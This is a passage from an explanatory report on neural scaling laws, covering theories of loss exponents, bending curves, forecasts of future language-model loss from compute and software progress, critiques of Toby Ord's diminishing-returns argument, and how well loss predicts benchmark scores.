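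Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data do not. They trained small transformers on random walks over a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which each step goes to a random neighbour. Nothing in these data follows a power law, yet the excess loss fell as N^(−1.03) with model size N and as D^(−0.75) with the amount of data D. A power-law learning curve is therefore not evidence of many rare patterns. In Hutter's earlier theory, most distributions also give a power law, with an exponent of 1, so only the small exponents need a special explanation.

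The learner may be part of that explanation. A program that simply counts the transitions in the random walks would reach an exponent of 1, better than the transformer's 0.75. Barkeshli and colleagues also made the data gradually more like real text, starting from sequences that preserve only the frequencies of token pairs. The size exponent fell from 0.98 to about 0.5, but the data exponent stayed near 0.5. On real text, the size exponent was 0.35 under one training set-up and 0.5 under another, so that exponent doesn't depend on the data alone.

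In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) varied the data more directly, using artificial languages generated from grammars of increasing complexity. Gzip compressed the simplest language to about 12% of its original size and the most complex to about 60%. Pandey trained transformers with 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens of each language and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each. From the simplest language to the most complex, the exponent for model size fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and the exponent for data fell from 1.31 to 0.14. The exponents changed little when the grammars varied but gzip compressed the languages by about the same amount.

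Pandey concludes that developers should shift compute from model size to data when the text is hard to compress. The direction is plausible, and Tan and colleagues likewise found that loss falls faster with model size on code than on fiction. But the individual constants are not reliable. Four of the five fitted loss floors are negative, including one of −1,693, though log loss can't be below zero. Pandey's linear rule for the data exponent also reaches zero for text that gzip compresses to 66% of its original size. For text that is harder to compress, the rule implies that loss rises with more data.

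Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue the opposite, that for current language models the data hardly affect the exponents. They attribute the exponents to three mechanisms:

- **Training time.** The network's last step, softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident about the next token, the corrections it receives get smaller, and this part of the loss falls as the −1/3 power of training time. If each step uses new text, the data exponent is also about 1/3.
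- **Width.** A network represents each token as a list of numbers and stores more features than the list has places. The features interfere with one another, which adds a loss proportional to 1/width.
- **Depth.** Layers that do similar work average out one another's errors, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/depth.

The number of parameters, N, grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, the excess loss falls as N^(−1/3). With the best split of compute, C, between model size and data, it falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute removes 32% of the excess loss. In this theory, better data or a better optimizer lowers the curve without changing its exponents.

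| Source | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla runs, corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| Quantization model, given the corrected size exponent | 0.348 | 0.258 |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | – | 0.141 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | – | 0.185 |

Liu and Gore's values are the closest to the corrected fit. They let the training-time exponent vary for four Pythia models and found it to be between 0.31 and 0.37. Michaud and colleagues had measured only 0.04 to 0.06 for training steps in the same family, without a floor, so these comparisons depend heavily on how the floor is treated.

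Fixed exponents conflict with other evidence. The Skaling fits imply compute exponents well below 1/6, and the fit to single-cell data gave size and data exponents well above 1/3. Liu and Gore limit their claim to data in which the next token is usually quite predictable, so it may not cover the cell data, but the Skaling results are for text. Liu and Gore suggest that the data determine the exponent early in training, when predictions are still vague, and that the 1/3 law applies later. That would reconcile their theory with Cagnetta's small experiments.

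### When should the curve bend?

In the theories of Hutter and Michaud, the exponent stays constant as long as rarer items or skills follow the same frequency law. If the number of items or skills is finite, loss eventually falls faster than the power law. If the rarest skills take more parameters than common ones, the curve of loss against model size flattens early. Real text may not follow a single law, since Barkeshli and colleagues found that the frequencies of token pairs in web text follow a power law whose exponent changes partway.

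The quantization model and Liu and Gore's theory make different predictions about what happens when fresh text runs out. In the quantization model, repeating old text cannot teach a skill that appears in it too rarely, so the data curve should flatten. Liu and Gore think that the number of optimization steps is the main limit on training, and that reusing a large and varied dataset may keep lowering the loss. In their theory, the exponents should change only if a new architecture or training method changes one of the three mechanisms.

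In the geometric theory, the curve flattens when the network reaches the entropy of the data or begins to overfit. Sharma and Kaplan also describe a manifold shaped like a pancake, which is wide in some directions and very thin in others. A small network can improve by dividing up only the wide directions, but a very large one can improve only by dividing up the thin ones too. The effective dimension then rises and the exponent falls. This may not happen until the network is very large, because the range of model sizes that follows one power law grows exponentially with d.

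In Cagnetta's theory, the bend occurs where the usable context approaches the model's maximum context. The theory also implies that the exponent changes wherever the decay of correlations changes, which in WikiText happens at a distance of about 32 tokens. Data with a strict hierarchy can produce an S-shaped curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a case in which the error falls slowly at first and then quickly, and the number of examples needed to reach the fast drop grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy.

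Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give a formula for curves that bend. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c0)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1·f)

Here x is compute, data or model size, d is the position of the bend, and f controls how gradual the bend is. Well before the bend the exponent is c0, and well after it the exponent is c0 + c1. The table uses invented values: a = 0, b = 4, c0 = 0.3, c1 = −0.2, d = 1,000 and f = 0.5.

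| x | Without the bend | With the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.005 | 2.005 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| 10,000 | 0.252 | 0.400 |
| 100,000 | 0.126 | 0.318 |

Each additional bend adds another factor to the formula. Caballero and colleagues fit it to cases such as double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again, and arithmetic, on which performance improves sharply only after a long delay. The quantization model offers a reason why the curves for such tasks bend more than the curve for the overall loss. A single task may depend on one or a few skills, while the overall loss averages over many.

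Caballero and colleagues' formula extrapolated considerably more accurately than the alternatives on the curves they tested. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) still describes such extrapolations as inherently uncertain. In the invented example, the two curves differ by only 0.1% at x = 100, so measurements up to that point could not reveal a bend that makes the loss 2.5 times higher at x = 100,000.

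## How far can the loss curve be extrapolated?

A curve can fit every run that researchers have made and still miss a bend just beyond them. Anyone who forecasts the loss of a future language model takes that risk, and also has to guess how much compute developers will have by then. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual formula for such forecasts:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute and L∞ is the loss floor. Researchers estimate L∞, A and α from smaller pilot runs of the same kind of model. A forecast for a particular year then takes four more steps:

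1. Multiply today's training compute by its expected growth.
2. Multiply the result by the expected gain in software efficiency. This gives the effective compute, the amount that today's methods would need to match the future ones.
3. Check that developers will have enough text to use the compute well.
4. Put the effective compute into the formula.

### Compute and text

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects the group's findings, gives these rates as of late 2026:

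- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.
- The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year.
- Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

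OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for a while their compute can grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share. But if their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years.

The loss curve describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also use compute for post-training, the training that follows, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for solving tasks), and for running the finished model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Pretraining compute may therefore grow more slowly and less smoothly than total compute.

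Estimates of the supply of text are rougher. The reference site Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a run that divides its compute optimally between model size and data would need about 70,000 times Chinchilla's compute to use that much text. But developers who want a model that is cheap to run train on far more text per parameter. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 study by Patel and Han, puts the ratio of tokens to parameters in the largest models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, a run with about 600 times Chinchilla's compute would use all 300 trillion tokens. Beyond that, developers would have to repeat or generate text.

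### How fast does software improve?

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated software progress from loss. It used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, on Wikipedia text and a standard collection of news text. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to these results with one change, which lets the size and data terms shrink by a fixed percentage each year.

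With this change, a year of progress can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. If the data term is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the amount of text, and is also multiplied by e^(−g) each year, then a year of progress lowers it as much as multiplying the text by e^(g/β) would. The same reasoning gives an equivalent yearly gain for model size. Compute is proportional to model size times text, so the equivalent gain in compute is the product of the two.

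By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain each year. Most of the fits had no loss floor because the data could not determine one, but adding a floor hardly changed the halving time. The estimated gain over nine years is about 22,000-fold, though no two models in the data had a gap that large.

Newer estimates vary much more widely:

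- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs side by side and extrapolated the differences to larger scales.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least compute needed for an existing level of ability falls. MIRI is a research institute that works on AI risk.
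- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post by Anson Ho, surveys the estimates and adds a best guess that includes post-training.

| Estimate | What the compared models share | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 | score on easy benchmarks | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | loss | 2.1× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
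| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | score on many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | ability, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | score on an index of benchmarks | 60× | – |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI could speed up its own development without more compute. Among the model's inputs, existing estimates differ most on the rate of efficiency progress, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his answer.

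Only the two estimates that hold loss constant apply directly to a loss forecast. Post-training can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text, and so can choosing training text that resembles the benchmark. Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss, because each had trained on a different collection of text. At a budget of 10^19 operations, they found that better text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the two cut it about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Most of the newer collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, so Patel and Han describe progress from better text as using up a finite stock.

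Even a 2-fold gain may be too high for a forecast that starts from a modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs, the older networks that some compression programs still use, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's account for 88% of the total gain they reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A curve fitted to well-balanced transformers already includes both, so multiplying compute by the historical rate of software progress counts the same gains twice.

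Epoch AI points out that the study also extrapolates, from experiments using at most 10^18 operations to conclusions about as many as 10^23. Ho also writes there that his 2024 paper wrongly assumed all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

### A worked forecast

The fits to Meta's training runs from earlier in the report show how much each input matters. Suppose the largest run so far has a loss of 1.95 nats per token, an invented figure. The Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.75 for these runs, which leaves 0.20 nats of excess loss that falls with compute as C^(−0.16). The newer Skaling formula, which lets model size and data interact, has a floor of 1.14, which leaves 0.81 nats of excess loss that falls as C^(−0.10). The table gives the predicted loss after three years.

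| Growth per year | Effective compute after three years | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 2.5×, software unchanged | ×16 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| Compute 3.3×, software 2.1× | ×330 | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Compute 5×, software 3× | ×3,400 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

Effective compute differs more than 200-fold between the top and bottom rows, but this changes the Chinchilla forecast by less than 0.1 nats. Switching formulas changes the middle row's forecast by 0.24 nats. So with the Chinchilla formula, even a very wrong guess about chips or software causes a smaller error than a wrong loss floor. The Skaling forecast is probably better for the next step up in compute, because its formula predicted Meta's three largest runs much more accurately, but forecasting three years ahead is a much longer extrapolation.

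### How accurate have past forecasts been?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known test of a loss forecast. The company predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code from runs that had used thousands of times less compute, and GPT-4's loss fell on the predicted curve. But the published chart gives compute only relative to GPT-4's, so outsiders can't refit the curve or see how much the prediction depended on the floor.

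The tests with published details used much smaller models. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of particle-physics data and then trained five larger ones. *InfoLaw* (2026) proposes a different formula, for language models, and tests it on larger models and new mixtures of training text. The table also includes Li and colleagues' Farseer results and a test from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, in which some models were trained on the same text up to 64 times.

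| Test | Runs in the fit | Runs predicted | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predict before you train* | up to 3 × 10^18 operations | up to 113 times more compute | mean 0.26%, largest 0.66% |
| *InfoLaw* | models below 1.5 billion parameters | up to 7 billion, and new mixtures | mean 0.15%, largest 0.96% |
| Farseer | up to 6.4 billion parameters | up to 25.1 billion | mean 0.50% |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14 and 30 million parameters | 60 to 600 million | typically about 8% |

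Even errors below 1% matter, because by the corrected formula only 0.157 of Chinchilla's 1.974 nats is excess. A 1% error is an eighth of that excess, about as much as the loss improves when compute doubles, and an 8% error would be as large as the entire excess. At 34 times Chinchilla's compute, a 1% error is equivalent to a fourfold change in compute. The last test in the table is harder than the others because of the repeated text, but the conclusion that the law "transfers cleanly" to larger models is generous.

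*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts too high a loss at the largest size tested, 1.07 billion parameters. The Farseer and Skaling results show errors in the same direction.

How quickly a forecast gets worse with distance depends on which constant is wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. For example, if the true exponent is 0.02 smaller than the estimate, the excess loss will be 5% higher than predicted after a tenfold extrapolation, 10% after a hundredfold one and 20% after a 10,000-fold one. The excess shrinks over the same distance, so the error in nats stays small. An error in the floor doesn't shrink with distance, so it can become as large as the excess. At 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute,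 the corrected formula predicts an excess of 0.03 nats, and the standard error of its floor is also 0.03.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and these predicted the loss well up to 268 million. They also compared several independent estimates of the scaling law, each from 128 training runs at every model size. The fitted curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because their estimated loss floors varied greatly.

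The choice of floor can even change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise their internal signals before each layer's computation with ones that do so afterwards. The first kind had a lower loss at the sizes they tested. The second kind seemed to overtake it at some larger size when each design had its own floor, but not when both shared one.

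Poor tuning is another source of error. With 4 random settings of the learning rate and similar options at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated badly, and an accurate law required 256 settings. Small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying the same small number of settings at every size therefore tends to overstate the loss of the small models, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic.

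Most published forecasts give a single curve with no uncertainty range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* criticises earlier methods for this and trains a network to predict a range instead. A range calculated from one formula still leaves out the possibility that the formula is wrong, and that possibility mattered most in the worked forecast. Forecasts can also become less reliable when model design changes. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), standard formulas for task scores became less accurate as the architecture and training settings moved further from those used in the fit.

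### Does halving the loss take a million times the compute?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in an essay, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". His argument starts from Kaplan's result that loss falls as C^(−0.05):

1. To halve the loss, a developer must multiply the compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million. Kaplan's chart shows this directly, since the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.
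2. If accuracy is 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The text needed grows as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th.
3. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grew that steeply.
4. The Chinchilla curve is worse still, because it bends on logarithmic axes and so falls more slowly than any power law.

The arithmetic in the first two steps is correct for Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. If there is a floor, the whole loss is a poor measure of accuracy. A program that predicts fair coin tosses reaches the best possible loss, one bit per toss, almost immediately. By Ord's measure, it would then need infinite compute to become twice as accurate. Similarly, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 nats if the floor is 1.817. For large models, halving the whole loss would therefore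 take more than a million times the compute, but most of that loss is not the model's error.

The excess loss falls faster. Gundlach and colleagues collect several of the exponents in the next table, and the rest come from fits earlier in the report.

| Fit | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (whole loss, no floor) | 0.050 | 1,000,000× |
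| Skaling formula, StepFun's runs | 0.07 | 20,000× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700× |
| Skaling formula, Meta's runs | 0.10 | 1,000× |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.154 | 90× |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.178 | 49× |

Ord's figure is between 50 and 20,000 times too high when applied to the excess loss. If it is only 50 times too high, halving the excess still takes a great deal of compute. The size of his error depends on the value of the floor, which is still unresolved.

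A floor also produces the bend in the fourth step. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.56 nats at 10^20 operations, 2.14 at 10^22 and 1.96 at 10^24. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss halves from the first interval to the second, from 0.038 to 0.019, but the excess over the floor falls by 56% in both. So the bend alone is not evidence that returns are getting worse than a power law. It also doesn't prove that the formula is right, since other curves bend too.

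Ord also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor each year and leave the curve's exponent unchanged. The LSTM experiments are a counterexample, because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's. But Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in the exponent between early and modern transformers, so Ord's description fits most of the changes since 2017.

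Ord's point that further reductions in loss take more and more compute still holds. By the corrected formula, the first 49-fold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla removes 0.078 nats, and the second, for a total of 2,400-fold, removes 0.039. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With the best split between model size and training data, each 70-fold increase would remove about half of the remaining excess loss.

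Gwern's one-line note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* suggests using "diminishing returns" only for results worse than the known power laws predict, since returns have always diminished in Ord's sense. By that definition, the tests above show no diminishing returns, because the larger models had a loss at or below the standard formula's prediction. Ord's definition is more useful for deciding whether a larger run is worth its price. He accepts that the price can be worth paying, since a model's economic value may grow much faster than any technical measure of its quality.

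Published replies have concentrated on that economic question. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ben West, a commenter, pointed to OpenAI charts in which compute and revenue both tripled each year. Ord answered that this would imply revenue grows with compute with an exponent very close to 1, which he found implausible for such a messy relationship. He thought it more likely that revenue was paying for compute than that compute was producing revenue. Nobody in the thread mentioned the loss floor, and Ord repeated that compute must double 20 times to halve the loss.

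Ord also made his forecast more specific. He is neutral on whether the pretraining laws will keep holding, but expects scaling to contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027. He bases this partly on a shortage of high-quality text and the cost of continued exponential growth. The loss formula can't settle this forecast, which also covers reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models.

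### What can compression contests add?

The contests have scored prediction the same way since 2006, and their curves look much like Ord's. When programmers gave one compressor more work, its output shrank with a slope between −0.025 and −0.054, a range that includes Kaplan's −0.05 for the whole loss. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because contest programs learn almost everything from one file, and programmers who add compute can't add text.

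The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much a fixed amount of text limits the loss. With one gigabyte of training text, about 250 million tokens, the data term of the corrected formula is 1.76 nats, about as large as the floor, and a larger model would not reduce it. With the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla trained on, the data term is 0.075 nats. Real contest programs do much better than the formula implies for such a small text, because they retrain on what they have already read and include hand-built models. But the steep diminishing returns in the contests come largely from the fixed file, so a developer who can still add fresh text should expect better returns.

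The contest programs' lesson about floors applies more directly to language models. The best contest program of 2026 was 17% below the floor of a curve fitted to three older ones. Language-model floors have a firmer basis because researchers fit them to many controlled runs. The contest programs also differed in method, which a single curve can't represent. Even so, a curve fitted to existing methods can't predict the arrival of a better one.

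Contests also give an independent estimate of software progress. Between 2017 and 2024, the compressor cmix reduced its output by 9.3% in about the same running time. At a slope of −0.037, in the middle of the measured range, that reduction equals the gain from about 14 times the compute, or 1.5-fold a year. On the smaller test file, cmix improved by only 3.9%, or about 1.2-fold a year. Both rates are below the 2.1-fold and 2.7-fold estimates for language models, and specialised tricks for the larger file inflate the 1.5-fold figure. After years of slow progress, the record-breaking program of 2026 made a gain equal to roughly a 140-fold increase in compute at the same slope. Progress in any single year can therefore differ greatly from the average rate, especially in a field this small.

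The pace of Hutter Prize records is not a guide to how fast language models will improve. The record on the larger file has fallen by about 1% a year, but the prize's rules limit running time and memory, and only a few people compete. Language-model developers increase compute severalfold each year and employ large research teams.

The contests would be a closer comparison if developers ran out of fresh text, since extra compute would then be applied to a fixed collection, though a far larger one. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term of the corrected Chinchilla formula is only about 0.01 nats, compared with 1.76 for a contest file. If the formula holds that far, limiting a language model to that text would raise its loss very little. But 300 trillion tokens is 600 times more than the largest run used to fit the formula, and the Skaling fits suggest that increasing size and data together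 could still reduce loss by much more than 0.01 nats.

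## Does a lower loss tell us what a model can do?

A forecast of loss is useful to most people only if a lower loss makes a model better at some task. To test this, researchers have compared many models to see whether those that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Others have used loss to forecast benchmark scores and then checked the forecasts against newer models.

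### Compression and test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models, of which 19 were general-purpose, 9 were for code and 3 were for mathematics. They measured each model's bits per character on recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They also averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

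The models' average scores fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on the line. Scores were typically 3.1 percentage points off the line, not much more than the two points that a small change to a test's wording can make. Earlier studies had found such a link among versions of a single model, but these models differed in design, tokenizer and training data.

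The link is strongest when the text resembles the test.

| Text compressed | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | TriviaQA, factual questions | −0.951 |
| Web pages | HellaSwag, choosing the ending of a passage | −0.881 |
| Web pages | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | −0.890 |
| Textbooks | MMLU | −0.930 |
| Program code | DS-1000, data-science programs | −0.946 |

The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. On HellaSwag, most of the models already scored above 80%, which left little room to tell them apart.

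Some models scored higher than expected from how well they compressed text. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in mathematics. Their loss on the benchmark questions was unusually low, which suggests that they had trained on some of those questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit, which is reasonable but makes the link between compression and scores look stronger. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than expected, and the researchers suspected task-specific training data but could not confirm it.

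Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with their 80 models and text from July 2026. They gave each model the 14,042 MMLU questions without examples and took the option from A to D with the highest probability as its answer. The rank correlation between accuracy and compression was −0.884 for scientific papers and code (95% interval −0.942 to −0.783) and −0.871 for all 14 kinds of text together. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't assume a linear relationship.

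The relation between loss and ability may not be linear for code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested coding models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing and explaining programs in several languages. It found that each fixed saving in bits per character multiplies the score by a constant factor. This curve had an error of 0.057, against 0.115 for a straight line, but the two errors may not be in the same units because the team took logarithms of the scores before fitting the curve. The curve must also flatten before the score reaches 100%.

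Formatting affected those scores too. On one benchmark, the model StarCoder2-3B returned 136 empty answers, but only one after a short extra round of training on the expected answer format. You can't predict this kind of failure from a model's loss on ordinary code.

### Is it just model size?

Larger models compress better and also score higher on tests, so size could produce much of the correlation. In Tan's fit, size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression rate. How much of the link remains among models of equal size depends on how closely the MMLU scores follow size, and the main analysis doesn't report that. The standard formula for partial correlation gives a rough idea, starting from −0.871:

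| Correlation of MMLU accuracy with size | Link between compression and accuracy at fixed size |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.60 |
| 0.85 | −0.38 |
| 0.90 | −0.08 |

The published result could therefore reflect a fairly strong link among models of equal size or almost none. Holding size fixed may also remove part of the real effect, since a larger model may score higher because it predicts better.

Tan and colleagues looked at what a general fit leaves unexplained, though only for compression. Models that compressed code unusually well also tended to compress scientific papers unusually well (a correlation of 0.838), but they did not tend to compress news unusually well (−0.015). Models therefore have strengths on particular kinds of text that their overall level does not explain. This fits Huang's finding that the choice of text matters, and it suggests that loss on text matching a skill gives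 some information about that skill beyond what model size gives.

### What 0.05 bits per byte can mean

Small differences in average loss add up over a long text. Suppose one model needs 0.65 bits per byte on a page of 2,000 bytes and a better one needs 0.60. The better model saves 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 bits, so it gives the whole page a probability 2^100, or about 10^30, times higher. At four bytes per token, the page has 500 tokens, and the better model makes each one only about 15% more probable on average.

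A ratio of 2^100 clearly shows which model describes the page better, but not which is better at any particular task, because the 100 bits may come from anywhere on the page. Suppose the page is a solved physics problem that ends in a three-digit answer. A model that can't solve it might give the right number a probability of 1/1,000, and a model that can might give it 0.9. The second model saves log2 900, or 9.8 bits, on the answer, which is 0.005 bits per byte averaged over the page and less than 1% of the page's loss.

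Going from complete failure to near-certain success on this problem therefore changes the average by a tenth of the 0.05 in the example. Most of the other bits go to word choice, names and phrasing. A model can improve a lot on those without getting better at physics, and a change in physics skill can be hard to see in the average. The average follows the skill more closely on text where the relevant steps are common, which is probably why matching the text to the test helps.

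### Forecasts that went from loss to test scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects three posts that use the link between loss and benchmark scores to forecast how larger models will perform. In 2020, Finnveden took the scores that OpenAI had published for eight sizes of GPT-3, grouped the benchmarks into categories, and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so size was a poor guide to how a model would score if its size and training data were well balanced. He therefore plotted the scores against loss, fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan's scaling laws to convert loss into compute.

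Scores in most categories improved at similar rates. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed near zero for the smaller models and then rose fast, and scores on a test that people had written to fool earlier models had barely begun to improve. Finnveden judged that near-perfect scores would need at least about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and that 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough.

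He later added Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to the charts. PaLM-2 was slightly above or slightly below the average trend, depending on how much compute one assumes Google used. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than the trend predicted on grade-school science questions, worse on a test of pronouns and a test of reading with arithmetic, and as expected on HellaSwag. On average, it was on the trend.

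This is a fair success, with two qualifications. By 2023 Finnveden had replaced Kaplan's law, his original way of converting compute to loss, with Chinchilla's, which predicts faster progress for the same compute. He also had to place PaLM-2 on the trend using leaked figures for its size and training data, and GPT-4 using an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations. He had expected GPT-4 to beat the trend because of better algorithms and fine-tuning, but it did not.

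Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, 2023) tested this kind of forecast more systematically, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures over five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and training data, and then to calculate the compute that a well-balanced model would need to reach that loss. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the smaller models and compared its predictions with the scores of the larger models, which he had held back.

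Predictions for models with ten times the compute were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for forecasts further ahead in compute. The forecasts could not predict when scores would rise steeply if all the models in the fit scored near the bottom. More than half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors. Average scores are therefore easier to forecast than single abilities, as the quantization model would suggest.

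Compute predicts what a model can do less well when the models come from different developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models, which are trained only to predict text. A single factor, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in Meta's older OPT family.

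Ruan and colleagues therefore measured scale by the benchmark factors themselves. Using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They also found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. One factor dominates, which helps explain why loss works as a proxy, since almost any broad measure of a base model will follow that factor.

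### The Direct Approach

The forecasts above need models that already score something on a test. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, try to do without tests. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, goes from loss to human-level work in five steps:

1. If an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent at that work.
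2. The excess loss, in nats per token, is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, one who knows the exact probabilities that both the human source and the model assign.
3. A real judge uses the evidence less efficiently, so the number of tokens needed goes up by a "slowdown" factor.
4. A scaling law gives the compute at which the excess loss is small enough for the model to pass over a text of a given length.
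5. The length depends on the job. For a scientific paper, for example, it might be the length of a typical paper.

The result is an upper bound on the compute needed, since a model may become good at a job long before its work can pass for a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a Go program that plays very well in a recognisably inhuman style.

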